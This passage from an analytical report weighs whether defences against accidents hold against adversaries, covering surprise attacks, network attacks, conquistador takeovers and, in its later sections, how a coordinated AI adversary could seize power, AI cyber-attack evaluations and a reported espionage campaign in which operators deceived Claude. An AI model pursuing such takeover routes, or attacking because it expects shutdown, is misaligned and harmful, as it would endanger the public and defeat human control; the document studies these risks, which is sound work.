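Even a well-run organisation may prepare for the wrong kind of threat. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) calculate how to divide a fixed budget among several sites. A defender facing chance events should concentrate the money on the sites where it reduces expected loss most, while a defender facing an enemy should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

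Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 10 points at either of two sites, one old and one new, and an accident is equally likely at each. Each unit of spending reduces the loss by 1 point at the old site or by 2 at the new one. The defender has three units to spend.

| Spending | Loss at the old site | Loss at the new site | Average loss from chance | Loss from an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three units on the new site | 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
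| Two units on the old site, one on the new | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first plan is the best one against accidents, but against an enemy it loses 2 points more than necessary. Its owner would not discover this weakness from even a long record of accidents.

Past accidents are also a poor guide to how likely an attack is. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from a century of river levels. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the usual engineering methods are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists look for information and research different attacks before they decide. Strengthening one target may make an attack on another more likely, whereas damming one river doesn't make a different river flood.

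### Three backups with the same flaw

The difference between the risk from accidents and the risk from attack can be very large for systems that rely on backups. Suppose a hospital has three backup systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all three share a flaw that an attacker can find and use, the risk that an attack disables all of them is 5 per cent, which is 50,000 times higher.

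That comparison assumes an attack happens. If the chance of an attack is only one in 1,000, the risk from the shared flaw falls to one in 20,000, which is still 50 times the risk of all three failing by chance. If the flaw does nothing until somebody triggers it, the hospital could also test its backups for years without finding it. Maersk's 150 copies of its user directory had the same weakness.

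### What happens when attackers choose the hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, suggests that some systems may withstand accidents and fail under attack for the same reason. It compared two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 points, or nodes, and 20,000 links. In one kind, every node had roughly the same number of links, while in the other, called *scale-free*, most nodes had a few links and a handful had many.

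They then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. Removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random made no difference to this distance in the scale-free network, because nearly all of them had few links. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. In the more even network, the choice of nodes hardly mattered. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 per cent at random again had no effect, while removing the most connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the distance. The Internet map broke into pieces once about 3 per cent of its nodes had been removed, starting with the most connected.

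Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, object that a node's number of links does not show where it is in the network or what it does. A router, the machine that directs Internet traffic, can handle a limited amount of data, so the more connections it has, the less each can carry. Engineers therefore put highly connected routers at the edge of the network, where their loss affects only local users, and use routers with a few fast links in the middle. Doyle and colleagues built two small networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links. The one that resembled a real academic network could carry over 100 times as much traffic as the one with central hubs, and still outperformed it after substantial damage.

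This is a convincing objection to the claim that the Internet's routers have a fatal weak point, although a later paper, *Towards attack tolerant networks*, still repeats that claim. The objection does not directly refute the calculation by Albert and colleagues, because each node on their Internet map was a whole network, such as a telephone company's. But a telephone company would usually be much harder for an attacker to remove than a router, so their result is less alarming than it first appears.

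Doyle and colleagues think the Internet has a different weakness. Its designers made it robust to parts that "fail off" by letting the other parts send traffic another way. It is much more fragile when parts "fail on", as when an attacker hijacks a machine that the rest of the network still trusts. Accidents mostly make machines stop, so a good record of coping with accidents is little evidence that the Internet can cope with hijacked machines.

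A simple map of connections is also misleading for power grids, because electricity does not simply follow the shortest path. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated how failures would spread in 40 areas of the eastern American grid. Simple measures of connection predicted the size of individual blackouts poorly. Even so, disabling the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72 per cent of demand, while disabling ten at random blacked out 20 per cent on average.

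In the same simulations, an attack on the ten nodes that carried the least power blacked out only 5 per cent of demand, so an attacker who misunderstood the grid could cause a smaller blackout than one who chose nodes at random. Using a different measure of traffic, an earlier paper had argued that attacks on low-traffic nodes could cause disproportionately large failures. Hines and colleagues measured the size of blackouts rather than their length, so their results don't show how quickly engineers could restore power.

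### The disadvantages of being an enemy

Unlike storms and viruses, enemies have to prepare in secret, which limits what they can do, and their preparations leave traces. Japan's fleet crossed the empty northern Pacific under radio silence to reach Pearl Harbor in 1941. Before 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda had to send its pilots to flight schools. Staff at one school in Minnesota became suspicious of another al-Qaeda member, Zacarias Moussaoui, and federal agents arrested him that August, though they did not discover the plot.

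Defenders can also mislead an enemy, which they can't do with a natural hazard such as a hurricane. In the Second World War, British intelligence controlled almost all of Germany's spies in Britain. It used some of them to persuade the German command that the main invasion of 1944 would come near Calais, and German divisions waited there for weeks after the Allies had landed in Normandy.

Deterrence can prevent some attacks, but it works much better on states than on groups that have little to lose. Keohane and Zeckhauser argue in *Ecology of Terror Defense* that threatening retaliation is no longer feasible as the main way to contain an enemy that is a terrorist group.

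Attackers make mistakes too, as the Polish energy attackers did with their slow file-destroying program. At Pearl Harbor, the Japanese left the fuel stores and repair yards largely intact, and the American aircraft carriers happened to be at sea. All these disadvantages reduce the number and quality of attacks, so they are good reasons to expect less harm than an ideal attacker could cause, but they do not help an institution respond faster to an attack that gets through.

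### Three surprise attacks

Surprise attacks are the most direct test, because they show how institutions perform when an enemy picks the time and place.

| Attack | Warning beforehand | Immediate loss | What happened to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Decoded Japanese diplomatic messages and a general war warning | About 2,400 Americans killed | Lost four aircraft carriers at Midway six months later and surrendered in 1945 |
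| New York and Washington, 11 September 2001 | A presidential briefing in August, and two hijackers already known to the CIA | Nearly 3,000 people killed | Lost its bases in Afghanistan within months |
| Southern Israel, 7 October 2023 | Hamas's plan of attack, in Israeli hands for over a year | About 1,200 people killed and 251 hostages | Lost most of the leaders behind the attack and control of much of Gaza |

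The historian Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* is the classic account of why such warnings fail. In 1941 several American agencies held relevant intelligence, but nobody had combined it. Secrecy and bureaucracy kept some of it from the people who needed it, and some was lost among signals that Japan would attack elsewhere, perhaps in Siberia. Earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*.

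Israeli officials made a similar mistake in 2023. The *New York Times* reported that they had obtained Hamas's plan but judged it beyond the group's abilities, and much of the leadership believed that Hamas did not want a war. In both cases, officials knew something about what the enemy might do but dismissed it because of what they believed the enemy wanted.

False alarms are a problem even for a very good warning system. Suppose a system detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 100. If an attack comes once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, the system will produce around 100 false alarms for each real one. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the resulting choice an analyst faces between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting until the situation is clearer.

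Weather forecasters face the same choice, but they get far more practice, and no one is trying to deceive them. Egypt held repeated military exercises before it attacked Israel in October 1973, so its final preparations looked like another exercise. Unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the storm, a good warning may also make an enemy call off an attack, and the analyst who gave it will then appear to have been wrong.

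The political scientist Richard Betts concludes that even "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *In Print*, 2007). He also warns that ambitious reforms may do more damage than they repair. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes a paradox in Betts's work, that accurate signals are always available before a major failure but failures are still inevitable. If Betts is right, a missed warning is weak evidence of a defence shortfall, because even the best achievable system would sometimes miss one.

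Pearce argues in *Strategic Blindness* that before Pearl Harbor and 11 September the agencies gave credible warnings and leaders chose not to act on them. This is a fair criticism of some decisions in 2001, but it goes too far for Pearl Harbor. Washington had told its commanders to expect war, but it named likely targets much further west. Northridge says in *Pearl Harbor*, a CIA article, that nobody in the American defence establishment suspected the Japanese fleet was near Hawaii. An officer who knows that war is coming but not where can reasonably take only some of the measures that would stop a particular attack.

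### How people respond once they know

None of the three attackers won decisively, mainly because of how the victims responded. Congress declared war the day after Pearl Harbor with one dissenting vote. American military spending rose from about 6 per cent of GDP in 1941 to 37 per cent in 1944, although it had already been rising because of the war in Europe. Northridge writes that the attack crippled America's power to retaliate for more than a year, which is hard to reconcile with the American victory at Midway. Six of the eight battleships the Japanese hit eventually returned to service.

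Some of the response on 11 September was faster still. The first aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8.46 am, and within about an hour the aviation authorities had ordered every aircraft over the United States to land. Passengers on the fourth hijacked aircraft learned by telephone what had happened to the others and attacked the hijackers at 9.57, so the plan stopped working 71 minutes after its first success. The plan had depended on passengers expecting an ordinary hijacking. An enemy may be able to exploit such an expectation only once, so a coordinated adversary would try to carry out every part of its attack at the same moment.

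It is less clear that people mobilise harder against enemies than against natural hazards. Congress approved $40 billion three days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, but also about $62 billion within eleven days of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and about $2.2 trillion in March 2020 in response to COVID-19. The difference is clearer in spending on prevention. In response to the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, the government increased its civilian biodefence budget several-fold within a year. John Mueller and Mark Stewart estimate in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that the extra cost of American homeland security exceeded $1 trillion in the decade after September 11. Few hazards have led to so much preventive spending per death.

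Some of that effort may have been misdirected. Betts discusses American intelligence's failure to prevent the attacks of 2001 alongside its false belief, soon afterwards, that Iraq had an arsenal of banned weapons. Analysts who have just missed a real threat have a strong reason to believe that the next apparent threat is real, and an enemy could exploit that.

Mobilisation also comes too late for the first victims. A country that mobilises in days can stop an enemy from keeping what it has seized, but not soon enough to prevent damage done within hours. Israel called up about 300,000 reservists in roughly two days, but the army's own inquiry found that the first troops reached the village of Nir Oz after the attackers had left. American air defences had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked aircraft in 2001 and no useful notice of the other three.

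These three cases probably make surprise attacks look less effective than they are, because in each the victim was much stronger than the attacker. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a single morning. It won the war in six days and still holds some of the land it took, although Egypt later recovered the Sinai. A surprise attack can therefore bring lasting gains if it removes the victim's ability to respond before it can mobilise.

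### Which failures carry over

Failures inside an institution are the most likely to recur against an enemy, because they slow its response whatever caused the emergency. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling attributes surprise partly to dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, decisions that internal disagreement drags out, and people who can't act until they are sure the moment has come. Governments made all of these mistakes in early 2020, with no enemy to deceive them. An enemy would make them worse by hiding its preparations and creating false alarms.

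Schelling also warns of "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". Countries that prepared for influenza and then faced a coronavirus had made this mistake. The mistake is more dangerous against an enemy, who can find out what the defenders expect and do something else.

Weak points that accidents reveal in equipment help an attacker only if the attacker can find and reach them. A bridge that carries every cable to a district is an easy target for anyone who notices it. The conditions that led to the Iberian blackout would be much harder to exploit.

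Reluctance to take precautions is probably the failure against accidents that least predicts failure against enemies. In 2020 the British government hesitated for weeks to restrict people's movements to slow the spread of COVID-19. In September 1939 it moved about 1.5 million people out of its cities in three days, before any bombs had fallen on them. The two decisions differ in many ways, including that in 1939 the public knew who the enemy was and the government had spent years planning for air raids.

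An attacker could avoid provoking that kind of response by making its attacks look like accidents. Institutions would then respond much as they do to accidents, at least until somebody worked out what was happening. The smaller Polish heat plant, for example, blamed a contractor for its stopped turbine.

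## Why capable human adversaries have not won decisive power

Spies have stayed in government networks for months, criminals have forced a major pipeline to shut down, and al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning. Yet no state, terrorist group or criminal network has exploited weak defences to gain lasting dominance over everyone else. Anyone who accepts the low-bar argument that these defences are poor has to explain why.

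Perhaps hardly anybody tries to win decisive power. Few people want to rule the world, states fear retaliation, and many attacks would leave the attacker worse off. Or perhaps people do try but fail, because their plots leak, they lose control of their operations, they make mistakes, or the defences are better than they look. Only failed attempts are evidence about the defences, since an absence of attempts could occur with strong or weak defences.

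### What a run of failures can prove

The table assumes that serious attempts at decisive power are independent. The middle column shows how likely it is that all of them fail if each has a 10 per cent chance of success. The last column gives the success rate at which a run of failures that long would happen only one time in 20, which is a rough upper limit on the true rate.

| Serious attempts | Chance that all fail at a 10 per cent success rate | Rough upper limit on the success rate if all fail |
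|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 5 | 59 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 20 | 12 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 50 | 0.5 per cent | 6 per cent |

Twenty failures in a row would be fairly good evidence that such attempts rarely work. Two would tell us almost nothing.

The number of serious attempts to win decisive power is probably closer to two than to 20. A serious attempt needs the aim, some means, and a plan that connects them. Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan each tried to dominate a large part of the world, though historians still disagree about whether Hitler meant to go beyond Europe. Some cults and terrorist groups have had the ambition without the means. A generous count might reach five, and five failures in five attempts are consistent with a success rate of more than 40 per cent.

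Alliances of countries that deeply distrusted one another defeated Napoleon, and later Germany and Japan. An attacker that people noticed in time would probably face a similar alliance.

People have tried to seize single countries much more often. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. The count leaves out plots that the authorities broke up before any attempt, so the success rate for all plots is lower. Still, a small group can take over a state, especially if its members are officers who command some of the state's troops. Nobody has taken over all states at once, and very few have tried.

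### Lack of ambition and fear of retaliation

The best evidence that few want decisive power comes from those who had an unusual opportunity to take it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of the bomb. The American government did not do so. This is an imperfect test of motive, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of western Europe.

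Criminals mostly want money, and those who get it by extortion need an economy in which their victims can still pay. After the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages, the group behind the attack announced that it wanted to make money and not to cause problems for society. It had good reasons to say this while the American government was looking for it, but its behaviour fits the claim.

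If capable human adversaries have not won decisive power mainly because they lacked the ambition, the historical record is weak evidence against the low-bar argument. Institutions would have survived because of that restraint, although they could not have defended themselves against a serious attempt.

Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for restraint among states. The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them in the mid-1980s, and neither attacked the other directly. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint was due to fear, because the two countries would also have avoided direct war if neither had wanted one.

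Retaliation seems to limit the severity of attacks more than their frequency. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* notes that after the NotPetya attack of 2017, the United States sanctioned Russia and indicted six of its military intelligence officers. That did not stop Russia's security service from attacking Polish energy sites in 2025. But hacking between states has mostly stayed below the level that would start a war. A state may also save its best options for a war, as China may be doing with the access that Volt Typhoon gained. The damage that states have done so far is therefore weak evidence of the most they could do.

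### Attacks that lose money

The economics of crime may explain why so many badly defended people come to no harm. In *When Does Targeting Make Sense for an Attacker?*, Herley (2013) asked, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" About two billion people were using the Internet at the time, and most neglected even basic precautions. If security were only as good as its weakest link, disasters should have been routine.

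Herley's suggested answer is that attackers have to make a profit. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Florêncio and Herley (2013), argues that an Internet criminal faces a whole population rather than one chosen victim. An attack that would work on some people isn't worth making if it loses money on average and the criminal can't tell in advance which victims would be profitable.

Suppose one house in 100 contains £5,000 in cash, burglars cannot tell which from outside, and each burglary costs £100 in time and risk. The average haul is £50, so a burglar who works for money will leave all the houses alone, even if none has a lock. If the cost falls to £20, every house becomes worth robbing.

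*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many victims there are from those that need effort for each victim. The first kind reaches vastly more people. An attacker who picks victims individually can compete only by finding people worth much more than average, which works only if value is visible and concentrated in a few people. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that many technically possible attacks are not worth making.

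This explanation supports the claim that institutions and people defend themselves badly, because it accounts for their safety without assuming any defence. If it is right, their safety depends on the attacker's costs and aims. The explanation says little about attacks by spies, who don't need a profit, or attacks on power stations, whose value is obvious. Targets would also be much less protected against an adversary that could identify the valuable ones with little effort.

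### Secrets that many people share

A human plot to take over the world would need many people, any of whom could reveal it. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, a plot of ten people has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for the year. A plot of 100 has a 37 per cent chance, and a plot of 1,000 has almost none. The Gunpowder Plot of 1605 had only 13 main conspirators, and an anonymous letter to a member of the House of Lords still helped to expose it.

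States can keep large weapons programmes secret much better than terrorist groups can. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Western governments suspected this, but learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Because the Soviet government already ruled a country, it could isolate its scientists, reward them well and threaten their families, which few terrorist groups could do on the same scale.

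Members of a successful plot may also turn on each other over what to do with their success. This is probably a weaker barrier than leaks. For example, the Spanish conquerors of Peru kept control of it despite fighting a civil war among themselves.

### Speed, intensity and control

Secrecy also limits attackers who work through computers. Maschmeyer calls their method *subversion*, which means secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system to turn it against its owner. Subversion takes few resources and carries less risk than war, but he argues that it forces attackers to choose between speed, intensity and control. Control here includes control over the effects as well as the machines.

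Learning how a target's system works takes time, so a fast operation is more likely to go wrong. A more intense attack has to reach more machines or more sensitive ones, and each extra victim is another chance for somebody to notice. Controlling the effects carefully takes longer still and usually means a less intense attack. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, took about five years to develop. A Belarusian company discovered it after it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond the plant.

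Maschmeyer tests the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

| Target or operation | Preparation | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers disrupted for up to 20 hours | Restored from backups before election day |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without electricity | Power back within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power cut in part of Kyiv overnight | Over in 75 minutes |
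| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted | Temporary and reversible damage |

Russian hacking did not turn Ukraine from its course towards the European Union, although Ukraine ought to have been an easy target. Russian spies had penetrated its institutions, much of its industry ran on Russian technology, and the main hacking group had seven years to practise. Of the hacking operations, only NotPetya did measurable economic harm, reducing Ukraine's GDP in 2017 by about 0.5 per cent. Russia gained Crimea and part of the Donbas in these years with soldiers and local proxies, and Maschmeyer finds no evidence that hacking contributed.

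Five operations by one country against another are a small sample, and some of the ratings are debatable. Maschmeyer rates BadRabbit as well controlled, although 65 per cent of its victims were in Russia. NotPetya's rating matters more for the low-bar argument. It was quick and caused enormous damage, but Maschmeyer counts it as a partial failure because it spread further than its makers intended. An attacker that didn't mind hitting bystanders, or didn't fear sanctions, would count it as a success. The trade-off therefore gives people much less protection from an adversary that wants to destroy their systems than from one that wants to control them.

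In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's theory ignores several key factors when it concludes that cyber operations have little practical use. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that they can be used in many situations but tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent, and decisive power is among the most important goals an attacker can have. In *A new and better quiet option?*, Maschmeyer (2023) finds that cyber operations can wear a country down but cannot achieve the other two aims of subversion, which are manipulating a government and overthrowing a country's rulers.

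Older methods have a better record than cyber operations at overthrowing governments. According to the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, the United States covertly tried to change foreign governments more than 60 times during the Cold War and succeeded in roughly 40 per cent of cases. Maschmeyer rightly cites her work as evidence that subversion usually fails, but that success rate is high for an attacker that can keep trying, even if most of the targets were much weaker than the United States. According to Ewbank's (2025) review of his later book on Cold War covert action and modern cyberattacks, Maschmeyer thinks cyber operations face even tighter limits than traditional methods. For example, a computer virus can't bribe a general as a human spy can.

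### Terrorists' mistakes and their victims' response

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-documented case of a group that wanted mass destruction and had the money and trained scientists to pursue it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war that his followers would survive. In 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. The cult then worked on biological and chemical weapons for several years. Its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve gas killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

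Japan's defences were poor. After the Matsumoto attack, the police spent months suspecting an innocent man who had reported it and whose wife was badly injured. They had evidence linking Aum to nerve gas well before the Tokyo subway attack. But Aum could not use the time these failures gave it. Its leaders ordered the subway attack in a hurry to disrupt an expected police raid. The police raided its sites two days later anyway, and arrested Asahara within two months. A 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, based partly on interviews with imprisoned members, found that the cult's strict hierarchy made weapons programmes easy to start but distorted how members developed and judged them.

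The Aum case suggests that an attacker can be incompetent even with money, scientists and a slow opponent. It does not show that the defences would have stopped a competent attacker. Talented people can usually get more of what they want through business or politics, so groups like Aum may be a poor guide to what talented people could do.

More competent terrorists often fail too, because violence turns people against them. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups on the American government's list of terrorist organisations. They had 42 policy goals between them and achieved three, or 7 per cent. All three successes went to groups that attacked military targets more often than civilian ones. Abrahms argues that people who see a group killing civilians conclude that it wants to destroy their society, and so see no point in making concessions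 to it.

His critics say that the sample exaggerates failure. It covered groups that still worried the United States in 2001, so it left out movements that had already won, such as the one that took power in Algeria in 1962. Robert Pape had earlier linked six of 11 completed suicide-attack campaigns to significant concessions. William Rose and Rysia Murphy pointed to the Madrid train bombings of 2004, three days before Spain elected a government that withdrew its troops from Iraq. These are fair objections to the 7 per cent figure, but the gains were concessions or, at most, one country, which is far from decisive power. Algeria's rebels also had the support of a large part of the population.

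Abrahms's mechanism also depends on the attacker wanting a concession from somebody. It would not protect people from an attacker that planned to take what it wanted without their agreement.

### Defences that work late

The remaining explanation is that defences are better than they look. Break-ins and red-team reports mostly show how easily attackers get in, but much of the strength of modern societies lies in how well they recover. The Ukrainian election commission, the Ukrainian power companies and the smaller Polish heat plant all recovered within a day.

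This explanation counts most directly against the low-bar argument, and it fits the evidence on intrusions well, since attackers often gained access but rarely controlled a system against its owner's efforts. But in nearly all of those cases, the attacker left the engineers, their equipment and the neighbouring region alone. The repairs show that people can take back a system after a limited attack. It is much less certain that they could do so during a sustained one, and the experience of Germany's synthetic oil plants suggests they might not.

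### Cortés and Pizarro

In the sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. According to Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025), Hernán Cortés started in Mexico with about 400 soldiers against an empire of about 6 million people, and Francisco Pizarro had about 180 in Peru against perhaps 10 million.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by the forecaster Kokotajlo (2020), uses these three men's conquests to argue that a takeover doesn't need overwhelming power. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, yet by 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo writes that the invaders had only somewhat better technology, knew little about the places they attacked, and fought each other. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size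 of his own that came to arrest him.

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' other advantage was the diplomatic and strategic skill they had gained from earlier conquests. Both Cortés and Pizarro seized an emperor under cover of a peaceful visit and then gave orders through him. This plan was arguably good enough because the rulers had never faced such an attacker.

Disease is the most common objection. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, and an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox came after Cortés had captured the Aztec emperor and fled the capital, and that it also killed the Spaniards' allies. Disease played no part in Afonso's success.

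Historians disagree about how much the epidemic mattered. EBSCO's *Aztec Empire smallpox epidemic* notes that Cortés gave it little weight, while Aztec chronicles call 1520 the year of the pustules. The historian Francis Brooks described it as "a mild attack of smallpox", which McCaa (1995) disputes in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*. A severe epidemic would make the conquests weaker evidence of what small forces can do in normal times, though an attacker might be able to wait for a crisis or cause one.

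The historians' objection about allies is more damaging. The archaeologist Carballo (2021) says in *Native conquistadors* that the Aztec empire could not have fallen without the native groups who joined the Spaniards. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the empire for decades and supplied food, a safe base and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. On Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies in the final assault, so the Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army. Publishers Weekly's review of the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war.

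Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, says it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires, because they did not do it alone. Native leaders used the Spaniards to pursue their own aims. Carballo adds that these leaders, going by experience, expected a victorious power to tax its subjects but mostly let them govern themselves, whereas Spain wanted direct control.

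Kokotajlo counts the Spaniards' allies as part of his case. He suggests that an AI system might win in the same way, by advising one human faction until the system became the real ruler. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, given after he had read more history, reaches the same overall view. He and the historians agree on most of the facts, but the historians argue that the small number of Spaniards is a poor measure of the force that won, while Kokotajlo emphasises that this small group ended up in charge of it.

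He is less convincing when he denies that the conquerors had many failures alongside a few successes. Pedro de Alvarado lost many people crossing the Andes in his attempt on the northern Inca lands, and found that a rival Spaniard had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for less than 30 years. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto later took more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States and made no lasting conquest, perhaps partly because the region had no large empire to capture through its ruler.

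The conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are still the best historical evidence that a small group can turn an adequate plan into lasting power over a much larger society. They also suggest that success depends on favourable conditions, since both empires had many enemies nearby or within and neither could reach the invaders' home country. Inca resistance continued until 1572, so even the quick victory over the Inca took four decades to complete.

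One reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked why nobody does the same today, when many small countries are weak and divided. The reader suggested that powerful states would punish an attempt, that people with power dislike such risks, and that there is little money in it. All three reasons depend on what human attackers fear or want.

### Which explanations would restrain AI systems

The table asks whether each explanation would also hold for a coordinated AI adversary.

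| Explanation | Would it restrain a coordinated AI adversary? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Few want decisive power | No | The low-bar argument assumes an adversary that wants it. Whether AI systems would want it is a separate question. |
| Retaliation deters states | Only partly | People could destroy its hardware, but it has no cities or citizens to threaten. If it expects people to shut it down anyway, it has little to lose by attacking. |
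| Attack often does not pay | Probably not much | Cheap labour makes more targets worth attacking, and an adversary that wants power can accept losses on the way. It would still need money and computers early on. |
| Large conspiracies leak and split | Uncertain | Copies of one system might have fewer reasons to betray each other, but this depends on how AI agents actually behave together. Human helpers could still talk. |
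| Covert operations trade off speed, intensity and control | Partly | It might learn how systems work much faster than people do. Wide attacks would still be easier to notice, and owners could still disconnect their machines. |
| Terrorists are often incompetent | Probably not for long | The argument assumes at least human-level skill. An inexperienced system might still fail at practical work, as Aum's scientists did. |
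| Violence hardens the victims | Partly | Victims would be less likely to make concessions and more likely to unite. This matters less if the adversary can disable them before they organise. |
| Defences are better than they look | Yes, if repairs remain possible | Backups and manual controls work against any attacker. They need engineers, spare parts and time, which a coordinated attack might remove. |

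## What changes when the attacker is many coordinated AI systems

People who expect AI systems to succeed where human attackers have failed usually point to five advantages. AI systems could be very numerous, act faster than people, work without rest, share the same aims, and try many plans at once. Karnofsky relies mainly on numbers, in a scenario where several hundred million copies of one system work together. Nobody has seen anything close to that, but there is now some evidence about smaller groups of *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running commands on a computer.

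### A test network with no defenders

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the most capable AI models. In one test, The Last Ones, a model has to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Model | Result |
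|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic), first test | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), first figure | Completed 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | Completed 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2, which anyone can download | Got about as far as Anthropic's older Opus 4.5, which did not finish |

The first result for Mythos Preview comes from Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, and the first for GPT-5.5 from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Six in ten is the highest completion rate AISI had published by October 2026. Companies have released stronger models since that test, so the best current rate is probably higher. With only ten attempts, six successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from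 about 26 to 88 per cent.

The test network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model starts with access to it and isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. A model that can finish a 20-hour attack on an undefended network might still fail against staff who disconnect infected machines within 20 minutes, as the water utility did in CISA's 2026 test.

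The results are more useful for estimating how many organisations an attacker could target, because they include prices. One attempt cost about $85 with two earlier Anthropic models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, although none of these models finished the attack. If a more capable model cost a similar amount, an attacker could afford to try attacking thousands of organisations, including many that human criminals ignore because attacking them would not be profitable.

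### Human spies with an AI workforce

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its AI model, Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the spying operation behind it, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the attempts succeeded (The Hacker News, 2025).

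Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's account, stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude also made mistakes that people had to catch, such as inventing login details or presenting public information as secret.

The share of the work the AI did is a poor measure of how independent it was. The spies chose the 30 targets, which took much less effort than probing them, but the campaign could not have happened without that choice. They also had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work. The campaign is good evidence that AI can supply a human attacker with cheap, fast labour, but almost no evidence that AI systems would share an attacker's aims.

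Anthropic could end its part in the campaign by banning the accounts. It could not have done this if the group had run a downloadable model on its own machines.

### The attack on Hugging Face

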